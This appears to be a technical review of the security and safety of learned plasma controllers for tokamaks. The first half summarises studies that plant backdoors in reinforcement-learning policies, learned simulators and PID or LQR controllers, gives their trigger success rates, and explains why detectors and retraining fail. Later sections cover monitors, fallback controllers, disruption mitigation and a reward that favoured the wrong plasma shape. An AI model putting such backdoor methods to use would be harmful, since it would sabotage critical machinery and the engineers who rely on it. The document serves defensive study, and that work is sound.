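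Policies with one backdoor kept 94% of their normal performance on average and took the attacker's action 85% of the times the trigger appeared. Rewards from four earlier methods had success rates between 30% and 74%, but Ma and colleagues tested only the rewards, so the comparison may be unfair to those methods. With several backdoors in one policy, the success rate of Ma and colleagues' own method fell to 68%.

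The task most like height control is CartPole, in which a policy moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Like a tall plasma, the pole needs continuous correction to stay in position. An uncompromised policy balanced it for 495 steps on average. When the attacker kept the backdoor active, the pole fell after about 10 steps. With the trigger absent, the compromised policies performed at 99.9% of the normal level, so their scores gave almost no sign of a problem.

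Other tasks were harder for the attacker. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the compromised policies kept only 82% of their normal performance, a drop that careful testing might reveal. Backdoors were also generally harder to add after a policy had finished training. On a walking task, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 33%. A tokamak team should therefore worry more about an attacker with early access to training than one with late access, although these tests did not cover the separate danger of an attacker editing the weights directly.

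### A robot with one sensor the attacker cannot change

In all these simulations, the attacker could change anything the policy observed. A real machine combines several sensors, and an attacker may be able to influence only some of them. Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, using a small wheeled robot that steers by camera and lidar, a sensor that measures distances with a laser. The attacker could place a printed patch in the camera's view but could not change the lidar readings. They trained the policy in a simulator and tested it on the real robot.

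| Method | Reached the goal, no trigger | Took the attacker's action, trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |

The three older methods had been much more successful in simulation. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to changing lidar readings and real camera conditions. Their own method, designed for this situation, largely overcame both. Sensors beyond the attacker's control therefore offer some protection, but an attacker who plans for them can get around much of it. Tampering with 15% of the training steps instead of 5% raised attack success to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time when the trigger was absent.

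The attack requires control over training itself, because the training algorithm has a separate step that pushes the policy towards the attacker's action. This is more access than the threat model describes, in which the attacker can only add images to a small part of the training data. The result is therefore better evidence about a dishonest supplier than about someone who can only contaminate data. It also comes from a single type of robot avoiding stationary obstacles indoors.

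### When the compromised part is a learned simulator

Tokamak researchers increasingly train controllers on models learned from past discharges, as in the tearing-mode experiment on DIII-D. Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) found in *When the World Lies* that such a model can pass a backdoor to a controller that someone else trains. The attacker released a compromised model and had no further access. The victim supplied the reward and the data, trained a new controller and never saw the trigger.

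The backdoor worked because the policy learned from the simulator's predictions. When the trigger was present, the compromised simulator misrepresented the situation so that the attacker's action appeared to be the best choice. On the strongest settings, the controller took that action at every step with the trigger and returned to normal when the trigger disappeared.

The attacker had to know what type of controller the victim would use, because a backdoor design that worked on a trained policy did not work on a controller that plans by searching through possible actions. The triggers were changes to simulated camera images, and nobody tested them on a physical machine. Success on the normal task sometimes fell to about 75% of the usual level. A tokamak team might notice a loss of that size, but could also blame it on ordinary differences between the simulation and the real machine.

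This attack would not work in the same way through NSFsim, because NSFsim calculates the plasma's behavior from physical equations. The attack would matter more if fusion laboratories began to share large learned plasma models that few of them had the resources to retrain.

### Backdoors in classical controllers

In *BADControl*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in linear quadratic regulators and in PID controllers, even though an engineer can read a PID controller's three gains. They did this by corrupting the driving data from which software calculated the gains. The regulator that researchers designed from EXL-50U data was of the same general type, so tokamak teams have a reason to protect tuning data even if they never use a neural network.

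The backdoor lay in how strongly the controlled car reacted to a repeated disturbance. Engineers measure this reaction by the gain at each frequency ω, which is the size of the resulting oscillation divided by the size of the disturbance. The largest gain at any frequency is the peak gain:

‖G‖∞ = max |G(ω)|

Corrupted data raised the controller's peak gain but left it stable, so the car drove normally until a disturbance arrived at the frequency where the gain peaked. In the cruise-control test, the attacker drove ahead of the victim and varied speed. In the lane-keeping test, marks on the road misled the victim's camera.

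| Result with the backdoor, in simulation | PID | Linear quadratic regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes, attacker accelerating at up to 3 m/s² | 33% | 78% |
| Crashes, attacker accelerating at 3.5–5 m/s² | 100% | 100% |
| Distance over the lane marking, as a share of the car's width | 62% | 43% |

Without the backdoor, every figure was zero. In the lane test, the researchers ensured this by choosing a disturbance that only just brought an ordinary car to the marking. In laboratory tests with small robots, the attack caused a collision in half of the attempts with the gentlest manoeuvre and in all attempts with two stronger ones.

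Acero, a program that searches for dangerous manoeuvres, ran 30 times against each type of cruise controller. It found one crash with the PID controller and none with the regulator. But searching for crashes may be the wrong test. An engineer with a reasonable model of the car could instead calculate the gain at every frequency and look for an unexpected peak. This calculation is routine for a linear controller. No equally complete one exists for a neural network, because its response can change with the size of the disturbance and the state of the machine.

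Burbano and colleagues also tested two defences. The simpler one penalises large values during tuning. It reduced the peak gain of the PID lane-keeping controller from about 2.5 to 1.5, but left the cruise-control regulator's at about 5. The second defence works only for regulators. It is mathematically proven to keep the peak gain below a chosen limit, provided that the corruption changes no data point by more than a set amount. The guarantee does not cover someone who edits the gains after tuning.

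### Defences for neural networks, and when they fail

Retraining a suspicious policy on clean data has given poor results. Ma and colleagues tried gentle and aggressive retraining. The aggressive form weakened the backdoor faster, but the policy's normal performance collapsed and did not recover. Riaño and colleagues found that the trigger still caused the failure after moderate retraining, and that stronger retraining badly damaged normal control.

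Another defence cleans each observation before the network receives it. Bharti and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2022, with a mathematical guarantee. It uses trusted observations to find the main patterns in which normal data vary, then keeps only those patterns:

cleaned observation = P × observation

where P is a matrix that removes everything else. The guarantee depends on the trigger lying outside the patterns that P keeps. Vyas and colleagues tested the method on the game Breakout, in which a ball knocks tiles out of a wall. It removed a white square in the corner of the screen but failed when the trigger was a missing tile, because missing tiles are part of the normal game. The calculation also took several days, longer than training the policy.

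Vyas and colleagues then looked for signs of the trigger inside the network. In a simple grid game, they recorded the activity of 64 artificial neurons during 10,000 clean episodes to find each neuron's usual range. Their detector raised an alarm when too many neurons went outside their usual ranges. The best version caught 92% of the episodes that contained the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of the clean ones.

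A real defender would probably do worse. The researchers compared nine detectors at 80 alarm thresholds each, and someone who has never seen the trigger cannot pick the best combination this way. False alarms would also greatly outnumber real ones if attacks were rare. If one discharge in 10,000 contained a trigger, only about one alarm in 330 would be genuine at these error rates.

Newer methods monitor the policy's actions. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *BehaviorGuard* that backdoors slightly shift the pattern of a policy's actions even when the trigger is absent. They use this shift to detect and suppress harmful actions during operation. A plasma controller's commands also change during normal operation, such as at the start of a ramp-down, so such a detector would need to account for what is normal in each phase of a discharge.

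Detection can also come too late. *PolicyGuard* (2026) points out that SHINE, an earlier defence that covers several kinds of attack, needs a complete episode before it can identify the suspicious steps. On a tokamak, the discharge would be over by then. Riaño and colleagues note that even an immediate alarm does not supply a correct command. Something else must therefore be ready to control the plasma.

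### What would carry over to a tokamak

An outsider cannot put a printed patch inside a tokamak. Burbano and colleagues expect that in closed environments a trigger would have to reach the internal sensor measurements, which requires access to the sensors, their electronics or the plant network. Someone with that access might not need a backdoor, because they could feed false measurements to an uncompromised controller. A backdoor would be more useful to an insider or supplier who expects to lose access before the machine runs. The trigger would then have to occur in the plasma without the attacker's help, so engineers would be more likely to encounter it during testing.

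Noise would make a backdoor less reliable, though perhaps not by much. When Burbano and colleagues added random errors of up to 0.6 m/s² to the attacker's driving, the number of crashes did not change. With errors of up to 1 m/s², 60% of the crashes still happened. A network trained with noisy measurements, like the one on DIII-D, might ignore very small patterns, but it could also learn to recognise a pattern despite the noise.

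The harm also depends on how long the trigger lasts. In the earlier example of a plasma that starts 1 cm too high, a full-strength command in the wrong direction takes about 5 milliseconds to push the plasma beyond recovery. The DIII-D network would issue about 20 commands in that time. A single noisy reading that happened to resemble the trigger would therefore probably do little harm. A false pattern that lasted for 20 commands would give other checks more time to detect it.

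The strongest natural protection is that a tokamak's magnetic sensors measure different parts of the same field. The currents in the coils, vessel and plasma determine all the readings together, so a false value from one sensor should conflict with the others. Engineers can predict each reading from the rest and calculate

residual = measured value − predicted value

A residual much larger than the usual noise suggests that a sensor is faulty or its readings have been falsified. Huang and colleagues did not compare camera and lidar data in this way, so their 83.5% success rate may not carry over to a tokamak. The cleaning method that failed on Breakout might do better with magnetic data, because a few currents explain most of the variation. Nobody appears to have tested this.

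This protection works only if someone builds it in, and the network that Subbotin and colleagues tested on DIII-D issues commands without the reconstruction that could expose an inconsistency. Thresholds would also have to allow for accidental errors, such as the constant offset that may have impaired a later DIII-D network. An attacker inside shared electronics, such as the single system that will process ITER's magnetic measurements, could possibly alter many readings consistently.

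In today's experiments, the people best placed to plant a backdoor are those who can already influence training. Careful records, independent retraining and separate approval of each new version therefore seem more useful than detectors tested mainly on games. A direct test on plasma control would not be expensive. One team could plant a known backdoor in a copy of a controller that runs only in simulation, and another could try to find it. Spirito and colleagues recommend that designers of fission reactors develop this ability to attack their own models.

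## The layers that limit a bad controller

Protective layers usually have to act before anyone knows why a command is wrong. A layer that blocks harmful coil voltages works whether the voltage came from a sign error, a backdoor or a false plasma-height signal, unless the cause has also disabled the layer. Some layers interfere with operation more than others, since a limit on commands has little effect on an ordinary discharge, while a mitigation system ends the discharge whenever it fires.

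### Limits on size and rate of change

A bad command first meets limits on its size, such as the final minimum and maximum values in PACMAN. These limits slow a bad controller down but don't stop it. In the simple model of height control, a constant push in the wrong direction, at a fraction f of full strength, moves a centred plasma by

z(t) = f · z* · (e^(γt) − 1)

where γ is the growth rate and z* is the displacement beyond which no command can bring the plasma back. With the earlier illustrative values of 100 per second and 5 cm, a full-strength push reaches z* after 7 milliseconds. If a limit holds the controller to 20% of full strength, this takes 18 milliseconds, and at 10% it takes 24. A tenfold reduction in strength therefore gains only 17 milliseconds.

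The same limit also weakens correct commands. A controller restricted to 20% of the full voltage can recover a plasma displaced by at most 1 cm, instead of 5 cm. A tight limit makes more sense if it applies only to the learned controller and leaves the full voltage available to a backup controller.

Limits on the rate of change stop sudden jumps, but they also delay corrections. Suppose the coil is pushing at full strength in the wrong direction when correct control resumes, and a rate limit makes the command take a time T to reach full strength in the right direction. The largest recoverable displacement is then

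z* · [2(1 − e^(−γT))/(γT) − 1]

For the same plasma, this is 4.5 cm if the reversal takes 1 millisecond and 1.3 cm if it takes 10 milliseconds. A tight rate limit on a height-control coil could therefore cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent. A tight rate limit on heating or gas does less harm because they act on the plasma more slowly.

Commands that are acceptable individually can also cause harm in combination. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* gives a simulated example with two loops, one controlling the plasma's horizontal position and the other its current. Each worked well alone, but with both running the plasma oscillated strongly because each loop's corrections disturbed the other. Separate limits on each coil would not have revealed this problem. Adding a derivative term to the loops solved it.

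A supervisory controller could cause trouble more gradually by requesting a slightly taller plasma each time. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can raise the growth rate without moving the plasma's centre. Each request could stay within its limits until the coils could no longer control the plasma. Preventing this requires limits on the plasma's state as well as on the commands, such as a maximum estimated growth rate. That estimate has to be calculated outside the controller.

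### Handing control to a simpler controller

A runtime monitor can track the plasma's state and, when necessary, switch command of the coils from the neural network to a simpler controller that engineers understand well. Control engineers call this a simplex design. It lets them use a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, without having to prove that it always behaves correctly. They do need to prove that the monitor switches in time and that the fallback can recover the plasma from whatever state it is in when the switch happens.

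The simple model shows how early the switch must come. Suppose the fallback can recover displacements up to z_f, and a time T passes between the monitor's last check and the fallback's first effective command. In the worst case, the learned controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction throughout that time. The monitor must then switch before the displacement exceeds

z_switch = (z_f + z*) · e^(−γT) − z*

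If z_f is 4 cm and the other values stay the same, the monitor must switch at 3.1 cm when T is 1 millisecond, and at 0.5 cm when T is 5 milliseconds. At about 6 milliseconds, no safe switching point remains, even for a plasma exactly on target. Limiting the learned controller to 20% of the voltage raises the 5-millisecond threshold from 0.5 cm to 2 cm. Command limits are more useful with a monitor because they give it time to act.

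In a real machine, the fallback's magnetic field also has to pass through the vessel. In the NSTX-U example, a coil at 1,000 volts takes 5 to 10 milliseconds to produce enough field to shift the plasma by 1 cm. At that plasma's growth rate of 84 per second, an uncorrected displacement would grow by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3 in that time. The tutorial also finds that a total delay of 1 millisecond would probably make control unstable, while the estimated delay in the real machine is 0.1 milliseconds. The monitor should therefore run alongside the controller instead of adding a slow check to every command.

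Engineers must base the switching point on what the fallback can do, which may be much less than the coils could theoretically do. For the same NSTX-U plasma, the calculated maximum controllable displacement was about 30 cm because the power supplies are strong. But the tuned controller overshot its target by 50%, which the tutorial calls acceptable but not highly robust. A monitor set to switch near 30 cm would probably switch too late.

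The fallback also starts with whatever currents the previous controller left in the coils. Nelson and colleagues describe why this would matter on SPARC, where the height-control coils are inside the vessel and the other coils, outside a thick double wall, act at least ten times more slowly. The control system will normally use the slower coils to bring the average current in the fast ones back to nearly zero over about 100 milliseconds. If a bad controller left the fast coils near their current limit, the fallback would have little spare current to move the plasma, and the slower coils could not help in time. The monitor should therefore check coil currents as well as the plasma's position.

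If a PID fallback runs in the background while another controller commands the coils, its integral term can accumulate a large error that the fallback cannot correct. Its first command after taking over could then be far too strong. Engineers can prevent this by continually adjusting the integral term to match the commands that actually reach the coils.

Tokamaks already switch controllers during a discharge. On EXL-50U, for example, the PID controller took back the height-control coil after the network's allotted time, but operators had planned that switch and it was not a response to a fault. *Integrated real-time supervisory management for off-normal-event handling and feedback control* (2020) describes something closer to a monitor on TCV. A supervisor rates the danger from several kinds of event and chooses between normal operation, recovery and a soft shutdown, each with control tasks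 prepared beforehand. In one experiment, operators added gas to push the plasma towards its density limit, and the supervisor was set to switch to recovery when the danger reached a medium level.

The TCV supervisor responds to danger in the plasma whatever the cause, so it could in principle respond to a bad controller too, but it is part of the digital control system it supervises. A more demanding test would give a deliberately faulty network control of the coils and have a separate monitor take back control shortly before recovery became impossible. None of the experiments with learned magnetic controllers described earlier included such a test.

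### Disruption predictors

A disruption predictor estimates whether the plasma is about to disrupt, so it can raise an alarm even if every command looked normal. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) notes that firing a mitigation system needs only a short warning, while a controlled ramp-down needs substantially more. Some signs of trouble also appear earlier than others. Locked modes can develop over tens of milliseconds, and a build-up of impurities over hundreds.

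A recent system on EXL-50U handles every step from measurement to gas injection. In *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested its neural network on 160 discharges. The network predicted 42 of the 51 disruptions at least 15 milliseconds ahead (82.4%) and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 discharges that did not disrupt (16.5%).

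False alarms would be a bigger problem on a machine that disrupts less often. If 4% of 1,000 discharges disrupted, a predictor with the same error rates would catch 33 of the 40 disruptions and raise 158 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false. On EXL-50U, where almost a third of the test discharges disrupted, three in ten alarms were false.

An older predictor, APODIS, had a lower false alarm rate at JET than the EXL-50U network. *Applications of Deep Learning to Nuclear Fusion Research* (2018) cites a detection rate of 85%, a false alarm rate of 2.5% and an average warning of 350 milliseconds. JET needed at least 30 milliseconds for mitigation. The comparison is rough because the machines, required warning times and available measurements differ. The EXL-50U network had only eight signals and could not use locked-mode measurements, which were not yet available in real time.

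Koshizuka and Yaguchi compared seven prediction methods on past discharges from three tokamaks. They required a warning at least 40 milliseconds before the disruption and scored each method by combining the share of disruptions it caught with the share of its alarms that were useful. Out of a perfect score of 1, the best averages were 0.78 on EAST, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on Alcator C-Mod.

Networks trained in the same way varied widely around these averages. On DIII-D, three versions of the best method, differing only in the random choices made during training, scored 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. The three were much more consistent at ranking dangerous discharges above safe ones, so part of the problem was choosing the alarm threshold. An operator would need to test the exact network and threshold that will run on the machine, because a good result for the method is weak evidence about any one copy.

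The study also provides little evidence about sudden loss of height control. The DIII-D database normally has one reading every 25 milliseconds, and a displacement with a growth rate of 100 per second grows twelvefold in that time. A predictor trained on such data can recognise slow changes that often precede a disruption, but a wrong coil voltage can destroy the plasma between two readings.

A bad controller could also create conditions that are missing from the predictor's training data. Pautasso and colleagues warn that predictors based on past discharges cannot extrapolate and become outdated as operation changes. Zhou and colleagues' results on EXL-50U are consistent with this. The false alarm rate was 7.2% when they mixed discharges from different periods for training and testing, but more than twice as high in the later discharges. The detection rate hardly changed.

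At JET, many false alarms occurred within 200 milliseconds of a real instability that did not end in a disruption, according to *Towards Transparent and Accurate Plasma State Monitoring at JET* (2025). Waiting to confirm an alarm can remove false ones but may also miss more disruptions. *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes* (2016) calculates that treating every locked mode of the type studied on DIII-D as disruptive would catch every disruption those modes cause, but about 25% of the alarms would be false.

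Predictors also depend on sensors that can fail as the plasma becomes unstable. In *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, one type of neural network detected no disruptions when its final measurements before the disruption were replaced with zeros. Using average values instead restored detection to 100%, but all 50 test discharges ended in a disruption, so an alarm that always sounded would have scored the same.

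### Shutting down while there is time

The mildest response to an alarm is to remove the cause. Zhou and colleagues cite a predictor on the Chinese tokamak J-TEXT that closes the gas valve when it predicts that the density will cause a disruption, with an average warning of about 40 milliseconds. If the cause is less clear, the control system can ramp down the plasma current and heating.

On ITER, the Plasma Control System carries out this shutdown while the interlocks count down to acting themselves. This works if the fault is in a cooling pump or a heating beam, but if the learned controller is the suspected cause, something else has to manage the ramp-down. A fallback designed only to hold a steady plasma would not be enough, because the plasma's vertical position often becomes harder to control as the current falls.

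A controlled shutdown is also the right response if the next layer is unavailable. In the early concept for ITER by Pautasso and colleagues, the control system slowly ramps down a healthy plasma if too few pellet injectors are ready, because the machine would lack adequate protection against a later disruption.

### ITER's disruption mitigation system

If a disruption is unavoidable, ITER's disruption mitigation system makes it less damaging. The system has 27 injectors, each holding a frozen pellet of hydrogen, neon or a mixture of the two. The largest pellets are 28.5 mm wide and 57 mm long. Jachmich and colleagues report that the system can deliver material within about 17 milliseconds of a signal from the Advanced Protection System.

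A fast valve releases high-pressure gas, which pushes the pellet down a tube at about 500 metres per second. The pellet then shatters against an angled surface, sending a spray of fragments into the plasma. ITER gave a total time of about 12 milliseconds in 2024, but a pellet needs that long just to cover the six-metre flight path. The later figure of 17 milliseconds is safer for planning. The US laboratories that develop injectors for ITER have installed prototypes on JET, DIII-D and KSTAR.

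Neon atoms turn the plasma's heat into light, which spreads the heat over a large area of wall instead of a few hot spots. Neon also controls how fast the current falls, and ITER's plasma has to absorb between 5 × 10²¹ and 3.5 × 10²² neon atoms to keep that rate within its limits. Hydrogen makes the plasma denser, which slows electrons down before they can run away.

The number of pellets depends on the state of the plasma. Jachmich and colleagues give a possible configuration for a 15 MA deuterium-tritium discharge:

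| Situation | Pellets |
|---|---|
| Low current, before the thermal quench | 1 of neon and hydrogen |
| Ordinary confinement, before the thermal quench | 7 of hydrogen, then 1 of neon and hydrogen |
| High confinement, before the thermal quench | 2 of neon and hydrogen |
| After the thermal quench | 1 of neon and hydrogen |
| Runaway beam already present, hydrogen method | 2 of hydrogen |
| Runaway beam already present, neon method | 7 of neon |

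The system therefore needs an estimate of the plasma type as well as a signal to fire, and a wrong estimate could lead to the wrong choice of pellets.

EXL-50U uses a simpler method, injecting gas through a fast valve. Zhou and colleagues measured a delay of less than 1 millisecond from measurement to command in almost every sample. In a separate discharge, the plasma had lost most of its heat about 5 milliseconds after the valve received its signal, and the current began to fall after about 13 milliseconds. The temperature measurements were 20 milliseconds apart, so the 5-millisecond figure is approximate. Zhou and colleagues do not report how much the gas reduced the heat or forces on the wall.

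### Where runaway electrons may still cause damage

Hydrogen can prevent runaway electrons only if the plasma absorbs enough of it. Jachmich and colleagues say a deuterium-tritium plasma needs about 2 × 10²⁴ atoms, ten times the requirement for ITER's first campaign. They expect a hot plasma with high confinement to absorb 78% of the injected pellet material, but one with ordinary confinement to absorb only 15%. A plasma that impurities have already cooled also absorbs little, so the pellets may work worst on some plasmas that are about to disrupt. A hot plasma that a bad controller has pushed off target might absorb more if the pellets arrive before the plasma touches the wall.

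Hydrogen that the plasma doesn't absorb stays in the vessel as gas. If a runaway beam forms despite the injection, too much gas makes the beam more likely to end in a damaging way. Comparisons between several tokamaks suggest that ITER should inject no more than 0.9 to 1.7 × 10²⁴ hydrogen atoms to avoid this. Even if the plasma absorbed all of it, that would be too little to prevent runaways in a deuterium-tritium plasma. Operators may therefore have to choose between improving the chance of preventing a beam and reducing the risk of damage if one forms.

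Injecting hydrogen first and neon later can help by cooling the plasma more gently. But on JET, the time between a pure hydrogen injection and the thermal quench varied greatly, and even a little neon shortened it to about 5 milliseconds. The delay depended on how much the plasma was already radiating, so ITER's firing logic will use the radiation level to help determine whether a two-stage injection is still possible.

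In simulations by Votta and colleagues, completely avoiding a multi-megaampere beam of runaway electrons required a long delay before the thermal quench, a lot of absorbed hydrogen, limited neon and an initial runaway current comparable to that of a single electron. Deuterium-tritium plasmas usually did not meet these conditions. Mitigation could therefore protect the reactor from heat and electromagnetic forces and still leave a dangerous runaway beam.

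### The cost of firing needlessly

Firing the mitigation system ends the discharge through a disruption, which is a reason not to fire it at the slightest doubt. *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* notes that even a mitigated disruption reduces operating time. ITER's injectors are designed to form new pellets within 30 minutes. The surfaces that shatter the pellets must also withstand several thousand impacts over the machine's life, and a mitigated disruption still puts some load on the structure.

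At full power, a false alarm could be worse than a delay. In the simulations of deuterium-tritium plasmas described earlier, most injection schemes left a runaway current above 2 MA, so injecting material into a healthy plasma could create a runaway beam. A faulty predictor connected to the mitigation system could therefore do serious damage even if it controlled no coils.

Pautasso and colleagues proposed a check to prevent some needless firings. Before firing, the mitigation system would determine whether an unmitigated disruption of the current plasma could exceed the machine's load limits. If not, it would let the disruption happen. This works at low current, but at 15 MA almost any credible warning would justify firing.

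### A time budget

Whether protection arrives in time depends on how far the plasma moves during detection, decision and response. For ITER, published growth rates are 5 to 20 per second, and Bandaru and colleagues assumed a detection threshold of 20 cm, or 10% of the minor radius, in their simulations.

**Detection.** An uncorrected displacement of 2 cm takes 115 to 460 milliseconds to grow to 20 cm. This is by far the longest part of the available time, and it is when a fallback controller would have its best chance of regaining control.

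ITER's central interlock controller repeats its checks every 0.1 milliseconds. Allowing 1 millisecond for its decision covers ten of these cycles and adds at most 2% to the displacement.

Injecting the pellets takes about 17 milliseconds. In the 18 milliseconds it takes to decide and inject, the displacement grows by a factor of 1.09 to 1.43, from 20 cm to between 22 and 29 cm.

On these figures, the plasma would move only modestly further before the pellets arrived. Some margin is necessary because models can underestimate growth rates by a factor of two. At a growth rate of 40 per second, the plasma's displacement would reach 41 cm, and more if the bad controller kept pushing in the wrong direction. Waiting 200 milliseconds to confirm the alarm, as in one of the JET tests, would multiply the displacement by between 2.7 and 55 before the system fired.

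The pellets remove much of the plasma's heat before it reaches the wall, but they do not push the plasma back to the middle, and the current takes another 50 to 150 milliseconds to fall. ITER's designers expect the plasma to drift, and they checked the aim of the upper injectors against a plasma 50 milliseconds after a 20 cm displacement is detected.

The same calculation gives a very different result for DIII-D, where *Statistical analysis of m/n = 2/1 locked and quasi-stationary modes* reports that 20 milliseconds is enough time to deploy gas injection. The table also includes the time a fallback would need on SPARC, for which Nelson and colleagues assume 0.2 milliseconds for filtering and 0.3 milliseconds for other delays.

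| Machine and response | Growth rate (per second) | Response time | Growth of the displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITER, pellet injection including decision | 5–20 | 18 ms | 1.09–1.43 times |
| DIII-D, gas injection | 100–400 | 20 ms | 7–3,000 times |
| SPARC, fallback controller | Up to 100 | 0.5 ms | Up to 1.05 times |

At DIII-D's highest growth rate, a displacement of 1 mm would in theory grow to 3 metres before the gas arrived, so the plasma would already have hit the wall. Gas injection there can protect against disruptions with earlier warning signs, but not against the fastest losses of height control, which only a fast fallback could prevent. On ITER, where disruptions can do far more damage, the slower growth makes both kinds of protection possible.

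### When several layers fail together

Extra layers help much less if the same fault can disable several of them. Suppose a monitor and a mitigation system each fail once in 1,000 emergencies. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. If 10% of each layer's failures are common-cause failures, meaning that a single cause disables both layers, they fail together about once in 10,000. Removing the shared cause would then help more than making each layer more reliable on its own.

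Shared sensors are the most obvious example. On EXL-50U, the disruption predictor receives the plasma's height, horizontal position and current through a data link originally used mainly for plasma control. A false height signal could cause errors in both the height controller and the predictor. The predictor also receives density and radiation measurements, so it might still detect the problem, but those measurements travel over the same link.

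Different instruments can also share hidden parts. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* looked at 300 discharges from MAST, a former British tokamak. The gaps in the density measurements exactly matched the gaps in the measurements of light from hydrogen, because the same electronic signal started both recordings. Two protective layers that each used one of these instruments could appear independent on a diagram but lose their data at the same moment.

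Protection can also depend on the control system's software. On EXL-50U, the central control system compares the predictor's output with a threshold and sends the command to inject gas, so a failure of that system could prevent the injection even if the prediction was correct. In the early ITER concept, the interlocks could fire the mitigation system without permission from the Plasma Control System, but they still relied on it to choose the injectors. ITER has since given the interlocks control of the mitigation system.

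Duplicate hardware protects against the failure of one copy, but not against a design error that both copies share. According to Karkinsky and colleagues, the two halves of ITER's central interlock controller are in separate server rooms, so a local power failure should not stop both. However, they use the same table of deadlines, so a wrong deadline would affect both. Protecting against a design error requires a second system with different logic, preferably one that measures something else.

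Shared models and training data are harder to spot. Suppose engineers train a learned controller in a simulator and use the same simulator to set the monitor's switching point. In the earlier example, the fallback can recover 80% of z* and the delay is 2 milliseconds. If the simulator gives a growth rate of 100 per second, the switching point is 2.4 cm. If the real growth rate is 200 per second, the safe switching point is only 0.5 cm. The simulator's error would make the controller more likely to lose the plasma and would make the monitor switch too late for the fallback to recover it. Engineers should set the switching point from experiments on the real machine, or at least from a different model.

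People can also be a common cause of failure. A small team may train the controller, choose the alarm threshold and set the interlock limits, and carry the same mistaken assumption into all three. A dishonest insider with access to all three could weaken them together. Different people should therefore be responsible for the controller and for the layers that limit it. For each sensor, computer, dataset and person, engineers can list every layer that would stop working if that one part were wrong. If the list includes both the controller and everything that could stop it, the machine needs another layer.

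## Testing and verifying a learned controller

Protective layers limit the harm a bad controller can do, but engineers still have to decide whether a network should control the machine. No single kind of evidence can settle this. Simulations can cover thousands of plasmas, but their results include the simulator's errors. Discharges on the real machine avoid those errors but are too few to reveal rare failures. A mathematical proof can cover inputs nobody has tested, but it holds only for the plasma model it assumes.

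### 1,024 simulated ramp-ups on EAST

In October 2026, Adishchev and colleagues at Next Step Fusion published a simulated test of a network that controls the start of an EAST discharge. The plasma begins as a small circle that touches the inner wall and carries about 41 kA. The network has 1.2 seconds to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma and make it diverted, meaning that a magnetic boundary, here with one X-point at the top and one at the bottom, holds it off the wall. Every millisecond, the network adjusts the currents in 12 coils and the flow of gas, while a conventional controller handles vertical stability.

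The same network has to reach many different targets. The researchers used a Sobol sequence, which spreads points evenly over a range, to choose 1,024 combinations of 11 target values, such as current, density, width and elongation. They simulated each combination once.

| Target plasma current | Formed a diverted plasma | Kept it for at least 0.5 s | Kept it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
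| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

Failures clustered at high current, especially in narrow plasmas. At 350 kA, the network was likely to succeed only if the target minor radius was at least 34 cm, near the top of the tested range of 24 to 36 cm. Adishchev and colleagues suspect that the other high-current targets are impossible without external heating. If so, these failures are due to the machine's limits rather than the network's. Searching the simulator for any sequence of commands that reaches those targets would help to test this explanation.

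Adishchev and colleagues describe everything below 300 kA as reliably reachable. The network formed a diverted plasma in 99% of those cases but lost about a quarter of them before the end. The percentages also don't show whether a lost plasma settled back against the wall or disrupted, and a disruption is much more of a concern.

### A reward that favoured the wrong shape

The policy stretched the plasma well beyond its target during the change to a diverted shape, probably because of how the reward was set up. Each step earns between 0 and 1 while the plasma touches the wall. The reward rises by 1 after ten steps with a diverted plasma and a current above 100 kA, so even a badly shaped diverted plasma then earns at least as much as a perfectly shaped one touching the wall.

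In all three discharges that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the X-points formed after about 0.2 seconds, just as the current reached about 100 kA. The elongation was already 1.8, but the target, which was rising steadily, would have been only about 1.3 then.

Adishchev and colleagues suggest that the extra elongation, which they saw with almost every version of the network, makes the change smoother and more stable. They may be right, but a more elongated plasma is also harder to hold in place vertically, and the policy left vertical control to another controller. The success rate did not reflect this problem because these plasmas were counted as successes.

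### What the map inherits from the simulator

A map of this kind shows designers which targets the network can reach in the simulator. The overall figure of 86% depends on the range of targets chosen, and would have been 99% if the range had stopped at 300 kA, so it is not the probability that a real discharge would succeed.

Adishchev and colleagues say they assume the simulator, NSFsim, is correct. Networks trained in NSFsim have controlled real plasmas on DIII-D, but with an error of about 4 cm in the height of the X-point. In the three simulated EAST discharges described in detail, the safety factor at the plasma's centre settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In a real tokamak, an instability usually sets in when this value falls below 1 and keeps it from falling that low. The simulated current may therefore be more concentrated than a real one, which would affect both the plasma's vertical stability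 and its shape.

Every simulation also started from the same plasma, so the map does not show how well the network would perform from a poor starting state. Adishchev and colleagues intend the network for planning discharges, not for real-time control, where they expect a conventional controller to be more accurate.

### How many clean discharges are enough

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of discharges and each discharge is an independent trial. The chance of n discharges in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

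(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Ten clean discharges, roughly the record of the EXL-50U network, show only that the failure rate is below 26%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 discharges without a failure, or about 4,700 with one. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (Bao, Sonker and colleagues, 2026) uses data from about 18,000 DIII-D discharges over nearly a decade. At that pace, 3,000 discharges would take all of the machine's operating time for about a year and a half.

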